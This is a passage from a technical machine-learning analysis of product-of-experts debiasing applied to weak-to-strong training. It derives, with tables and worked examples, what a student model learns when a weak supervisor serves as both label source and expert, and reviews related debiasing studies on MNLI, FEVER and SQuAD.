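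He et al. ran a similar test on SNLI with a hypothesis-only expert. Their debiased models lost at most about 5% in accuracy as the cue became more common, while ordinary training lost about 20% at p = 0.9. SNLI has 549,367 training examples, so even at p = 0.9 about 37,000 would have had a misleading prefix. The number of visible errors may therefore matter more than their share of the data. Accuracy also declined at high p when they removed every example with a reliable prefix and trained on the rest. Those models had no cue to learn, so He et al. conclude that the remaining loss comes from having too few useful examples.

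At p = 1, every prefix is correct. He et al. reason that nothing in ordinary training then discourages the model from using the cue, while the debiased model receives no gradient because the expert predicts every label perfectly. Both models perform at chance on the test set. They say that correcting the bias would require more information, such as new or augmented data.

A supervisor that serves as the expert for its own hard labels is also at p = 1, because its answer matches every label. Burns and colleagues tested a literal version of this by putting the supervisor's answer in every prompt. Even with their auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student's own confident predictions, PGR in that test averaged only 0.046 and varied widely between tasks, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

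The comparison with the cheating feature is loose. A model that follows an uninformative prefix scores at chance on the test set, while a student that follows its supervisor matches the supervisor's accuracy. A prefix is also much easier to learn than a real supervisor's pattern of errors. When Burns and colleagues put the errors on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors, so ordinary weak-to-strong training may avoid some of the copying that a prefix would cause.

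The gradient vanishes when the expert has a perfect cue because the expert becomes almost certain of every label. A real supervisor is often unsure. If it is 70% confident in a hard label and the student's predictions are still uniform, a gradient of size 0.3 pushes the student towards that label. Hard labels therefore do teach the student something, but the size of the push depends on the supervisor's uncertainty and not on whether the label is correct.

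## What does the student learn when the supervisor is both label source and expert?

The push on one example shows which way the student moves next. The student ends up where the pushes stop, and that point depends on the type of label. We derive the results below from the loss function and partly check them against experiments on similar setups.

With cross-entropy, the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability of its class minus the target probability. In product-of-experts training, the prediction comes from the combination of supervisor and student:

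gradient on m_k = softmax(w + m)_k − target_k

Gradient descent raises m_k, the student's logit for class k, when the combined probability of that class is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above the target. The label type changes only the target.

### Soft and sampled labels

A soft label is the supervisor's own distribution, so the gradient becomes

softmax(w + m)_k − softmax(w)_k

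The gradient is zero for every class only if adding the student's logits m to w leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, so this happens when the student's logits are the same for every class. After we remove the expert, such a student gives every class the same probability, which in a two-class task means 50% for "true" and 50% for "false" on every input.

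The student with the lowest loss gives every class equal probability. The loss is the entropy of the supervisor's distribution, which the student can't change, plus a term that measures how far the combined distribution is from the supervisor's. That term is zero when the two distributions match, which happens only if the student is uniform, and positive otherwise. The ratio that Xiong and colleagues derive gives the same answer. It is 1 for every class because the label frequencies and the expert's probabilities are identical here.

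He et al. describe how the gradient becomes zero when the expert predicts the gold label perfectly. With the supervisor's soft labels, a student with equal logits for all classes gets zero gradient however confident the supervisor is, even on examples where it is only 55% sure.

Small and large students can reach this optimum equally easily, because any network can output a constant by setting the weights of its last layer to zero. A larger student therefore gains nothing from its extra capacity, even though weak-to-strong training is meant to use that capacity.

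Training penalizes a student for using knowledge of its own. Suppose a calibrated supervisor assigns 95% probability to "true" on each of 100 statements, so 95 are true and 5 are false. Its logit is w = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The table shows the average loss of the combination for three students: one that is uniform (m = 0), one that has the right answer to every statement (m = 3 on the true ones and −3 on the false ones), and one that copies the supervisor (m = 3 on all 100).

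| Student | Gold labels | Supervisor's soft labels | Supervisor's hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.199 | **0.199** | 0.051 |
| Right on every statement | **0.036** | 0.321 | 0.039 |
| Copies the supervisor | 0.300 | 0.300 | **0.003** |

The student that is right on every statement has the lowest loss of the three when trained on gold labels, which is why the method works in natural language inference. With the supervisor's soft labels, it has the highest loss, because its knowledge makes the combined prediction disagree with the supervisor on the 5 false statements and makes it too confident on the 95 true ones.

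Sampled labels give the same result as soft labels on average, because their pushes cancel as they did in the "nobody" example. With 1,000 statements at 95% confidence and a uniform student, the pushes add up to 47.5 in each direction on average. In a single draw, the two totals typically differ by about 7, in a random direction. Ordinary training on the same labels starts with a net push of 450 towards "true". Sampling therefore adds noise but no information. The noise could still move the student, particularly with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales small gradients into steps of normal size.

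Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) came close to this outcome with gold labels in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They trained a smaller model on its own, froze it and used it as the expert for a larger one. The smaller models had at most half as many parameters as the larger ones but did well on the tasks by themselves. Performance with these experts was always poor, and sometimes close to random chance. They give no figures, but suggest that the smaller models had learned far more than the bias, so the larger model avoided valid ways of solving the task. In terms of the ratio above, a strong expert nearly matches the label frequencies and leaves the main model an almost flat target, while a supervisor paired with its own soft labels matches them exactly.

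The same paper's main method also adds the logarithm of each class's overall frequency to the logits and keeps it at test time. With this change, the ideal student would predict the class frequencies instead of guessing uniformly. The difference would be small on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, because they converted all 22 datasets to two classes and roughly balanced them.

### Hard labels

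A hard label has a target of 1 for the class the supervisor chose and 0 for the others. The combined probability of the chosen class is always below 1, so the gradient always pushes the student towards that class, though less strongly as the student's logit for it grows. A student flexible enough to fit every label therefore ends up with the supervisor's decision on every training example, including the wrong ones.

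The next table tracks one statement that the supervisor labels "true" with 95% confidence. Positive numbers are pushes towards "true" and negative numbers are pushes towards "false".

| Student's logit m | Student's own probability of "true" | Product, soft label | Product, hard label | Ordinary training, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | +0.230 | +0.280 | +0.831 |
| −1 | 27% | +0.075 | +0.125 | +0.681 |
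| 0 | 50% | 0 | +0.050 | +0.450 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.031 | +0.019 | +0.219 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.043 | +0.007 | +0.069 |

In the soft-label column, the push changes sign at m = 0, so it moves the student back toward equal probability for both labels from either side. In the hard-label column, the push is positive throughout. Ordinary training on soft labels also has a stopping point, but at m = 2.94, where the student gives the same 95% as the supervisor.

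Like ordinary training on unlimited data, the hard-label product ends in imitation, but it takes longer to get there. To see how much longer, treat the student's logit on one example as a free parameter that moves at a speed equal to the push. Starting from m = 0, the time to reach a given m is

m + e^w × (e^m − 1)

With ordinary training on hard labels (w = 0), the student reaches m = 1 after 2.7 units of time. With product-of-experts training, it takes 3.6 units if the supervisor is 60% confident and 33.7 if it is 95% confident. After a limited amount of training, the student would have copied most of the supervisor's uncertain decisions and few of its confident ones.

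This delay is the strongest argument for the proposal. Suppose a statement is false and the student correctly gives "false" a probability of 73% (m = −1). Ordinary training on the hard label "true" pushes the student past 50% for "true" after 1.6 units of time, while product-of-experts training takes 13 units. If training stops between those times, the student keeps a correct answer that ordinary training would have overwritten. But the delay is just as long for a correct label with the same confidence.

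A student that is too limited to fit every label has to disagree with some of them. In the product, disagreeing with a confident label adds little to the loss. At m = −1, the loss on the hard label "true" is 0.13 in the product, compared with 1.31 in ordinary training. Such a student would therefore first stop fitting the labels the supervisor is confident in and keep fitting the uncertain ones, where agreement reduces the loss more.

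If we added the supervisor as an expert to the original weak-to-strong experiments and changed nothing else, the ideal student would predict a uniform distribution on the language tasks and reward modelling, which used soft labels. On the chess puzzles, which used hard labels, it would copy the supervisor's moves.

### Scaling the expert

Since a full-strength expert leaves nothing to learn from soft labels, a natural repair is to weaken it. Multiply its logits by a number λ, so that the combination is λw + m. The gradient is then zero when λw + m equals w up to a constant, which gives

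m = (1 − λ)w

The table shows the ideal student for a supervisor that gives "true" 95%.

| λ | Student's logit | Student's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 2.94 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −1.47 | 19% |
| 2 | −2.94 | 5% |

When λ is below 1, the student is a less confident copy of the supervisor and makes the same decisions. When λ is above 1, the student prefers the class to which the supervisor assigns the lowest probability, so with two classes it is wrong wherever the supervisor is right. No value of λ keeps the supervisor's correct answers and removes its errors, because λ scales the supervisor's logits by the same factor whether its answer is right or wrong.

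With hard labels, training always pushes the student towards the supervisor's choice, and λ only changes how fast. For a 95% confident label, the push at m = 0 is 0.19 at λ = 0.5, 0.05 at λ = 1 and 0.003 at λ = 2.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a version of the scaled expert with gold labels. They trained a copy of the main model on a small random sample for several epochs and used it as the expert for the remaining examples. To recover useful signal from examples that the expert had down-weighted, they raised its probabilities to a power that started at 1 and fell steadily during training, then renormalised, which is the same as lowering λ. With this annealing, accuracy on HANS fell from 68.5% to 66.8%, still above the 61.5% of ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 80.7% to 81.9%, according to figures listed by Sanh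 and colleagues.

With gold labels, lowering λ exposes the model to more of the information in those labels, but when the supervisor writes the labels, it only exposes the student to more of the supervisor. At each step of the schedule the ideal student is (1 − λ)w, so annealing starts from a uniform guess and moves towards a copy of the supervisor. If λ reaches 0, the last stage is ordinary weak-to-strong training.

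Utama and colleagues also found that an overconfident expert was better at identifying biased examples, and they trained theirs for several epochs partly to make it more confident. Doing the same here would be harmful, because sharpening the supervisor's predictions as expert but not its labels sets λ above 1 and inverts the student's predictions.

Recalibration can have a similar side effect. Xiong and colleagues correct an expert's confidence by dividing its logits by a temperature fitted on labelled data. If we recalibrate the expert but not the soft labels, λ is 1 divided by the temperature. For an overconfident supervisor with a temperature of 1.5, λ is 0.67, and a 95% label leaves the student at 73%. For an underconfident supervisor, the temperature is below 1, so λ is above 1 and the student is inverted. Recalibrating both the labels and the expert brings λ back to 1, and the student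 is uniform again. With gold labels, by contrast, recalibration improved the main model because it brought the expert's confidence in line with labels that didn't come from the expert.

### Adding ordinary cross-entropy

Sanh and colleagues trained some of their models on a weighted sum of two losses, with a weight of 1 on the product-of-experts loss and 0.3 on ordinary cross-entropy. On the supervisor's soft labels, each loss has its own pull. The product pulls the student's logit towards 0 and ordinary cross-entropy pulls it towards w. With two classes, the sum has one stopping point, which always lies strictly between them:

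- At m = 0, the product's gradient is zero and ordinary cross-entropy pushes towards the supervisor's choice.
- At m = w, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is zero and the product pushes back towards 0.

With Sanh and colleagues' weights, the logits for a 95% confident label balance at m = 1.52, a probability of 82%. For a 60% confident label, they balance at about 52%. The student again makes the same decisions as the supervisor, but with less confidence.

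The result also holds for more classes. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for the student's logits gives

exp(m_k) ∝ p_k / (p_k/A + α/B)

Here p_k is the supervisor's probability for class k, α is the weight on ordinary cross-entropy, and A and B are positive constants shared by all classes. The right-hand side rises with p_k, so the student ranks the classes in the same order as the supervisor. It rises more slowly than p_k, so the student's distribution is flatter than the supervisor's.

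With gold labels, changing α trades performance on the original dataset against performance on adversarial examples. When Sanh and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 1.9 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the model's score rose from 85.4 to 88.1, but its score on an adversarial version fell from 56.7 to 55.1. When the supervisor writes the labels, α moves the ideal student between guessing uniformly and fully copying the supervisor, and at no point is the student better informed than the supervisor. With hard labels, both losses push the student towards the supervisor's choice, so adding them only speeds up the copying.

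### Letting the student choose the expert's weight

A fixed λ gives the expert the same weight on every example. Clark and colleagues instead proposed a learned weight g(x), which the model computes from its last hidden layer, so the combination becomes g(x)w + m. A softplus function keeps g(x) positive, so the model can't reverse the expert by giving it a negative weight. In weak-to-strong training, one would hope that the student lowers g(x) where it has evidence that the supervisor is wrong.

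With soft labels, the gradient is zero when m = (1 − g(x))w. This holds for any weight g(x), so if the student can reproduce the supervisor's logits, infinitely many solutions have the same loss. The student copies the supervisor at g(x) = 0, predicts a uniform distribution at 1, and has the supervisor's logits with the signs reversed at 2. It can also copy the supervisor on some examples and reverse it on others. The starting point and the optimiser therefore determine which solution training finds. Xiong and colleagues note that their formula for the best main model fails when the weight is learned, even with gold labels.

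If the student can't reproduce the supervisor exactly, the solutions are no longer tied, and a uniform student fits best. When the student's best estimate of the supervisor's logit has error e, the combination with weight g(x) misses the target by (g(x) − 1)e. This miss is zero only at g(x) = 1, where the student contributes nothing.

The model can also make the expert irrelevant by absorbing the bias into its own predictions and setting the expert's weight, g(x), near zero. Clark and colleagues saw this happen with gold labels. On Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages, the average weight was 0.13 with one of their experts. On a version of the TriviaQA question-answering dataset with some question types held out, it was 0.25. They therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the weighted expert, softmax(g(x)w), which pushes the weight up because entropy is lower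 when a distribution is concentrated on one class. The averages rose to 5.16 and 5.01, and scores on the difficult test sets improved. Clark and colleagues think the new weights were so high partly because their experts were very weak.

This penalty would do damage if the student trained on the supervisor's soft labels. A student able to reproduce the supervisor can reach equally low cross-entropy at every weight, so cross-entropy wouldn't stop the penalty from raising the weight. For a label that is 95% confident in "true", the entropy of the weighted expert falls from 0.199 at a weight of 1 to 0.019 at a weight of 2, and it keeps falling as the weight grows. The student has to compensate with m = (1 − g(x))w. At a weight of 2, it gives "true" only 5%. At a weight of 5, close to the averages that Clark and colleagues measured, it gives "true" less than one chance in 100,000. A student that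 can't reproduce the supervisor well would stop short of this, because its errors grow with the weight.

Choosing a smaller penalty wouldn't remove the problem, since in the ideal case any positive penalty favours inversion. Clark and colleagues used penalties from 0.005 to 2.0 and chose them based on performance on the test sets. Choosing the penalty this way with a weak supervisor would require gold labels.

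With hard labels, the model would learn a large weight on the expert everywhere, and the student would get hardly any gradient. At a weight of 5 and 95% expert confidence, the gradient on a student with uniform predictions is less than one millionth. The student learns almost nothing more from that example, though it doesn't end up inverted.

### Evidence that models learn to subtract the expert

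In Clark and colleagues' synthetic experiment with two added tokens, a real network learned part of an inversion even though it had gold labels, so at least partial inversion can occur without ideal optimisation. The expert could use only the first token, which matched the label with 90% probability in 80% of the training examples and was random in the other 20%.

Averaged over both groups, the first token matches the label about 79% of the time, so the expert gives the class indicated by that token a probability of about 79%. In the random group, the true frequency is only 33%. With full subtraction, a main model with no other information would give this class about 6%, which brings the combined prediction to 33%. The trained model gave it 22.5% on average, so it had learned to subtract only part of the expert's prediction. With the learned weight, the figure was 34.5%, close to the unbiased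 value, and accuracy on test data with a random first token was about 4 points higher.

The cause was an expert more confident than the labels justified. This can't happen when the supervisor is the expert, λ = 1, and the student trains on the supervisor's own soft labels, because the expert's confidence then matches the labels on every example. Raising λ above 1 or applying the entropy penalty makes the expert more confident than the labels again.

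A model has to compute an expert's prediction to subtract it, so its internal representations should contain more of the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily they could extract known biases from a model's representations. The harder they pushed a model towards debiased predictions, the more bias its representations encoded. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the comparison on MNLI, SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Every debiasing method it tested, apart from the one it introduced, made at least one bias easier to extract than in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

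These results are consistent with subtraction but don't prove it, because a model can encode a feature for other reasons. They are evidence against the idea that a student trained with λ above 1, or with a large learned weight, would be free of the supervisor's errors, since it would have to model those errors closely to invert them. The student can ignore the errors only at λ = 1, where it can also ignore the task.

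### What changes with limited training

All of these end points assume that training reaches the optimum, but real weak-to-strong training stops well before that. The optimum can be a poor guide to practice, because ordinary students beat their supervisors even though they would purely imitate them at the optimum. This raises the question of whether limited training could make the proposal work in the same way.

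A student trained on the supervisor's hard labels might still generalise well. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) analyses a simplified setting in which a strong model learns from a weak model's hard labels and can represent the weak model perfectly. Even when the weak labels are close to random guessing, the strong model can generalise well because it extracts enough signal from a large number of them. So a student can fit the supervisor's labels on the training examples without copying its decisions on new ones. The result is for ordinary training, but hard labels in the product carry the same signal at a lower strength, so some of the benefit could remain.

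The student in that analysis succeeds by finding signal in the labels. This doesn't work with soft labels when the expert is at full strength, because the expert already accounts for all the signal in them. If the student starts with equal logits for every class, as it roughly does with a new classification layer with small weights, every gradient is zero from the first step, so training doesn't change the student.

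A student may instead start with predictions from pretraining, for example if we read its answer from the probabilities it gives to the words "true" and "false". Training on soft labels then pulls m back towards 0 at a speed that depends on the supervisor's confidence c. For small m, the pull is about c(1 − c) × m. This is 0.24m at 60% confidence and 0.048m at 95%, so the student's initial predictions fade about five times faster at 60%. At 95% confidence, the pull also depends on whether the student agrees with the label. In the earlier table, it is 0.230 at m = −2, where the student disagrees, and only 0.043 at m = 2, where it agrees. The student therefore loses its disagreements with a confident supervisor sooner than its agreements, even where the disagreements would have corrected the supervisor's errors.

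Early stopping would preserve some of the student's knowledge by interrupting this process. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, it can also capture a gain in accuracy on gold labels, which often rises before it falls because the student first learns from the weak labels which task to perform. With soft labels and a full-strength expert, there is no reason to expect that initial rise, so the student would probably be most accurate before training starts.

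A weakened expert, with λ below 1, is a partial exception. The student then learns towards (1 − λ)w, which is roughly ordinary weak-to-strong training with a less confident supervisor. If the student has trouble fitting the supervisor's errors, it could still end up better than the supervisor, for the same reasons as in ordinary training. The expert would not contribute to this improvement, since it only shrinks the target.

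*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models brief training on weak labels as a mixture of two sources, the pretrained model and the weak data. Both are biased, so in this framework the mixture does not in general converge on the correct answer, even with unlimited data. Adding the supervisor as a full-strength expert on its own soft labels replaces the weak data in this mixture with a uniform guess. The pretrained model's errors would remain, with no weak labels to correct them.

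## What happens to the supervisor's correct, confident labels?

The student still learns from hard labels, unlike soft ones, but the expert delays it from learning the supervisor's confident labels, whether they are right or wrong. Since a reasonable supervisor's confident labels are mostly correct, the delay mostly affects correct labels.

### The weight on each label

Take a task with two classes and a student that starts undecided, with 50% on each. The product then equals the supervisor's own prediction, so the labelled class gets a probability of c, the supervisor's confidence, and the push towards the label is

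1 − c

In ordinary training, the push at this point would be 0.5 on every example. In product-of-experts training, a label with 60% confidence keeps four fifths of that push, and a label with 95% confidence keeps one tenth.

Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline weights each example by 1 minus the probability that the expert assigns to the correct label. If the supervisor writes hard labels, that probability is its confidence c, so the weight is again 1 − c. For an undecided student, reweighting and the product of experts distribute the training signal across examples in the same proportions.

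Clark and colleagues wanted the main model to focus on the examples that the expert gets wrong. With gold labels, the weight of such an example can approach 1. With the supervisor's own hard labels and two classes, the supervisor's confidence c in its label is at least 0.5, so no weight exceeds 0.5, and the examples with the most weight are those where the supervisor was close to guessing.

Other debiasing losses have the same problem. The debiased focal loss in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* squares the weight, so a 60% label counts 64 times as much as a 95% label instead of 8 times. The loss in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* also gives confident labels less weight. The paper presents the method as a way to weaken spurious correlations while "preserving the contribution of informative examples". But a correct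 label with 95% confidence is among the most informative a weak supervisor can provide, and all of these losses reduce the weight of such labels the most.

Confident examples also stop contributing to training earliest, because their gradients are the ones Sanh and colleagues describe as "cropped". If the supervisor gives a label 95%, the gradient on it is 0.05 at the start. If the supervisor gives a label 60%, the gradient falls that low only once the student itself gives the label 93%.

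How the gap changes depends on how the student learns. If its logits rise equally on all examples, as when it learns a pattern they share, the push on a 60% label grows from 8 times to almost 13 times the push on a 95% label. If it fits each example separately, with each logit rising at a rate equal to its push, the ratio shrinks to about 2 after 20 units of time. The confident example gets the smaller push throughout, but 1 − c describes the push most accurately early in training.

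### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated supervisor labels 1,000 statements, 500 with 95% confidence and 500 with 60%. Then 475 of the confident labels and 300 of the uncertain ones are correct, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. The table shows the total pushes on an undecided student.

| Labels | Number | Total push, ordinary training | Total push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confident, correct | 475 | 237.5 | 23.75 |
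| 95% confident, wrong | 25 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 60% confident, correct | 300 | 150 | 120 |
| 60% confident, wrong | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Share of the push from correct labels | | 77.5% | 63.9% |

The product reduces the push towards wrong labels by 28%, from 112.5 to 81.25, and the push towards correct labels by 63%, from 387.5 to 143.75. The confident half of the data gets only 11% of the weight. In effect, the student learns from a supervisor that is 63.9% accurate instead of 77.5%.

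At each confidence level, the weights of correct and wrong labels shrink by the same factor, so the weighting doesn't separate them. Confident labels are still right 19 times out of 20, but the less accurate level now has a larger share of the total weight, which lowers the weighted accuracy of the labels overall. Squaring the weight, as in the debiased focal loss, lowers it further, to 60.5%.

Ordinary training on the supervisor's soft labels has the opposite effect, with confident labels pushing harder than uncertain ones. The initial push is c − 0.5, which is 0.45 on a confident label and 0.10 on an uncertain one. Statements where the supervisor is right account for 88.6% of the total initial push.

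With gold labels, the same supervisor would be a useful expert. Its 25 confident mistakes would each get a push of 0.95 towards the right answer. That adds up to 23.75, the same as the total for its 475 confident correct answers. Its 200 uncertain mistakes would get a total push of 120, as would its 300 uncertain correct answers. Half of the training signal would therefore come from the 225 statements that the supervisor gets wrong. With the supervisor's own labels, those statements provide 36% of the signal, and all of it points to the wrong answer.

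### A student that already knows something

A pretrained student may favor the right answer before training. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 73% on every statement, which is a logit of 1. The push then also depends on the probability the student gives the label, and it is larger on wrong labels because the student gives them only 27%.

Wrong labels already have a disproportionate influence in ordinary training. With the same 1,000 hard labels, they make up 22.5% of the data but produce 44% of the total push. Their share rises to 66% in the product. The push towards wrong labels falls from about 165 to 132, but the push towards correct ones falls much more, from 208 to 68. The 475 correct, confident labels provide about a third of the signal in ordinary training and less than 5% in the product.

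The supervisor's correct, confident labels would have reinforced what the student already believed. Product-of-experts training removes most of that reinforcement, so the remaining signal mainly trains the student to change answers it had right. Training more slowly would not help, because the proportion of reinforcing to harmful signal would stay the same.

### When does the weighting help?

The worked example is a case of a general rule. Let a be the accuracy of the labels at confidence c. We can derive the accuracy of the weighted labels in three steps:

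1. Weighted accuracy is the average of (1 − c) × a, divided by the average of 1 − c.
2. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the average of (1 − c) × a is average(1 − c) × average(a) + Cov(1 − c, a).
3. Cov(1 − c, a) equals −Cov(a, c).

Dividing by average(1 − c) gives

weighted accuracy = average accuracy − Cov(a, c) / average(1 − c)

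In the example, the covariance is 0.0306 and the average of 1 − c is 0.225. The weighting therefore lowers the accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, from 77.5% to 63.9%.

For a calibrated supervisor, a equals c, so the covariance is the variance of c. A variance is never negative, so the weighting lowers accuracy unless the supervisor is equally confident in every label, in which case it makes no difference. If the supervisor's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, accuracy falls from 75% to 66.7%. If the supervisor is certain of half the labels and guesses the other half, accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, because only the guesses have any weight.

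Overconfidence alone doesn't reverse this effect. Suppose the supervisor gives half its labels with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. It is overconfident at both levels, but its more confident labels are still more accurate, so the weighting lowers the labels' accuracy from 67.5% to 57.8%.

The weighting helps only if the supervisor tends to be less accurate where it is more confident. For example, suppose half its labels have 95% confidence and are right 50% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 65% of the time. The weighting raises the average accuracy of the labels from 57.5% to 63.3%, though deleting the confident labels would raise it slightly more, to 65%. A supervisor that relies on a misleading cue could behave this way. For instance, one that had learned the "nobody" cue would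 be confident and often wrong on data where the cue no longer holds.

### Are real weak labels calibrated?

Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels are "typically well-calibrated". They say this when discussing an experiment on the language tasks and chess that kept only the most confident labels. Calibration is plausible in their setup because the supervisor trains on gold labels and then labels new items from the same dataset. There may be exceptions, and a supervisor can be calibrated overall but confidently wrong on some kinds of item. But if most weak labels are close to calibrated, the covariance is positive, and using the supervisor as the expert makes the effective labels worse.

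Xiong and colleagues found that recalibrating an overconfident expert can improve the main model when it trains on gold labels. If the expert also wrote the labels, recalibration only reduces the harm from weighting. Correcting the confidence of the overconfident supervisor above to 80% and 55% raises the weighted accuracy from 57.8% to 62.7%, which is still below the labels' unweighted accuracy of 67.5%.

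Temperature scaling can't change the sign of the effect either, because it keeps a two-class supervisor's labels in the same order of confidence. If accuracy rises with confidence before scaling, it still does afterwards, and the covariance stays positive.

### The same cost with gold labels

Debiasing loses some useful training signal even when people write the labels. Methods that give less weight to examples the expert gets right assume that the main model would solve those examples by the same shortcut. They lose useful signal when the main model has better reasons for the same answer. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and on FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

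Their main model was BERT-base. They compared it with two kinds of biased model, a BERT-base that saw only the hypothesis or the claim, and TinyBERT, which saw the whole input. They looked only at "easy" items, those that the main model and the biased model both classify correctly, and checked whether the two relied on the same words:

1. Remove one token at a time from the input and record how much the model's logit for the correct class changes. This gives a list of numbers, one per token, that shows which tokens the answer depends on.
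2. Compute the cosine similarity between the main model's list and the biased model's list. It is high when the two depend on the same tokens.
3. Ask two people to judge, for 250 items in each of the four combinations of dataset and biased model, whether the models used similar evidence.
4. Use these judgements to choose a similarity threshold, and count the easy items that fall below it.

The similarity scores matched the human judgements well. In every combination, a randomly chosen pair that the annotators called similar scored higher than a randomly chosen dissimilar pair at least 92% of the time. The table shows the counts on the validation data.

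| Dataset | Biased model | Items both models get right | Share of those handled differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis only | 5,381 | 32.0% |
| MNLI | TinyBERT | 6,090 | 32.4% |
| FEVER | Claim only | 12,627 | 30.0% |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 13,328 | 49.5% |

For a third to a half of the easy items, the main model relied on different words than the biased model did. In one MNLI example, the biased model predicted contradiction mainly because of "never" in the hypothesis. The main model also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is closer to reading the two sentences together. Amirkhani and Pilehvar call down-weighting such items an unnecessary waste of training data.

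When the hypothesis contradicted the premise, the main model mostly relied on the same cues as the biased model, but it was more likely to treat entailed hypotheses differently. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest down-weighting examples less in classes where the two models often differ, such as supported claims in FEVER.

They also caution that the main model could rely on different words and still be biased, since it could be using another shortcut. The share of wasted examples is therefore probably lower than the table suggests. Removing one word at a time is also a crude test because it can miss differences in how two models combine the same words.

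The TinyBERT rows are the most relevant to weak supervision, because TinyBERT reads the full input, as a weak supervisor does. If a student resembles BERT here, it has its own evidence for a third to a half of the answers it shares with its supervisor. Those labels are worth learning from, but the product weakens their effect on the student most when the supervisor is confident.

### Using the evidence behind an answer

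Amirkhani and Pilehvar later turned this finding into a training method. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, compare the two models' evidence during training and use the comparison to choose between losses. They replace word removal with a cheaper measure, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it. The cosine similarity of the two models' scores, ρ, lies between 0 and 1. The loss on each example is

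ρ* × (product-of-experts loss) + α × (1 − ρ*) × (ordinary cross-entropy)

Here α is a fixed weight, and ρ* is ρ raised to the power p^β, where p is the probability the product assigns to the gold label and β is also fixed. If the combined prediction is confident and right, p is near 1 and ρ* is close to ρ. In that case, an easy example gets the reduced weight only if both models rely on the same words. If the combined prediction is wrong, p is near 0, ρ* is close to 1, and the product-of-experts loss applies in full.

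The table gives average accuracies in percent over six runs, all from Modarressi and colleagues' replications. FEVER Symmetric is a test set that pairs each claim with every label, so the claim alone does not help predict the label.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
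| Both losses, fixed weights | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| Both losses, weighted by similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

On MNLI, the similarity weighting kept all of the product of experts' gain on HANS and recovered 1.7 of the 3.6 points that the product had lost on ordinary test data. This is some evidence that part of the lost accuracy came from down-weighting examples that didn't need it.

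The FEVER comparison is less controlled, because the similarity method used a claim-only expert and the two rows above it used TinyBERT. The claim-only expert with fixed weights scored 86.1% on FEVER and 65.2% on FEVER Symmetric. Similarity itself therefore added about 1.8 points on the symmetric set, less than the standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. Modarressi and colleagues say they didn't try larger models because results vary so much that tuning needs many runs.

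The method seems able to keep the student learning from a weak supervisor's correct, confident labels, since it uses information that the supervisor's confidence doesn't contain. To estimate its effect on hard labels, we treat ρ* as a constant, set α and β to 1 as Modarressi and colleagues did on MNLI, and choose a low similarity of 0.2. For a correct label given with 95% confidence and an undecided student, the push toward the label rises from 0.05 to 0.40, close to the 0.5 of ordinary training.

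The same happens to wrong labels. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 73% and the supervisor contradicts it with 95% confidence, the push towards the wrong answer rises from 0.13 to 0.58. A student that disagrees with its supervisor probably relies on different words, so similarity would often be low in these cases. Returning to ordinary training when similarity is low makes sense with gold labels, which are right whichever words the main model used, but with the supervisor's labels it restores the full pressure to copy a mistake, often where the student had good reasons to disagree.

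## How do working weak-to-strong methods treat the supervisor's confident labels?

In product-of-experts training, an undecided student learns least from the labels its supervisor is surest of. Among the methods that have improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training, some instead let the student keep answers it is confident in, and others select the labels most likely to be right.

### The confidence loss

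Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by adding a second term to the loss, which trains the student towards its own current answer. They call this an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's prediction, f_w is the supervisor's soft label, and f̂ is the student's own prediction turned into a hard answer. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. This is the same as training on one mixed label:

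target = (1 − α) × f_w + α × f̂

The student's answer counts as "true" if the probability it gives to "true" exceeds a threshold. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples exceed it. This method uses the knowledge that the two classes are about equally common, and it is impractical when there are many classes. Balancing made little difference for most datasets and model pairs but helped significantly in a few.

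They also raise α linearly over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Early in training, the student hasn't yet learned which task it is doing, so reinforcing its answers then would presumably do harm.

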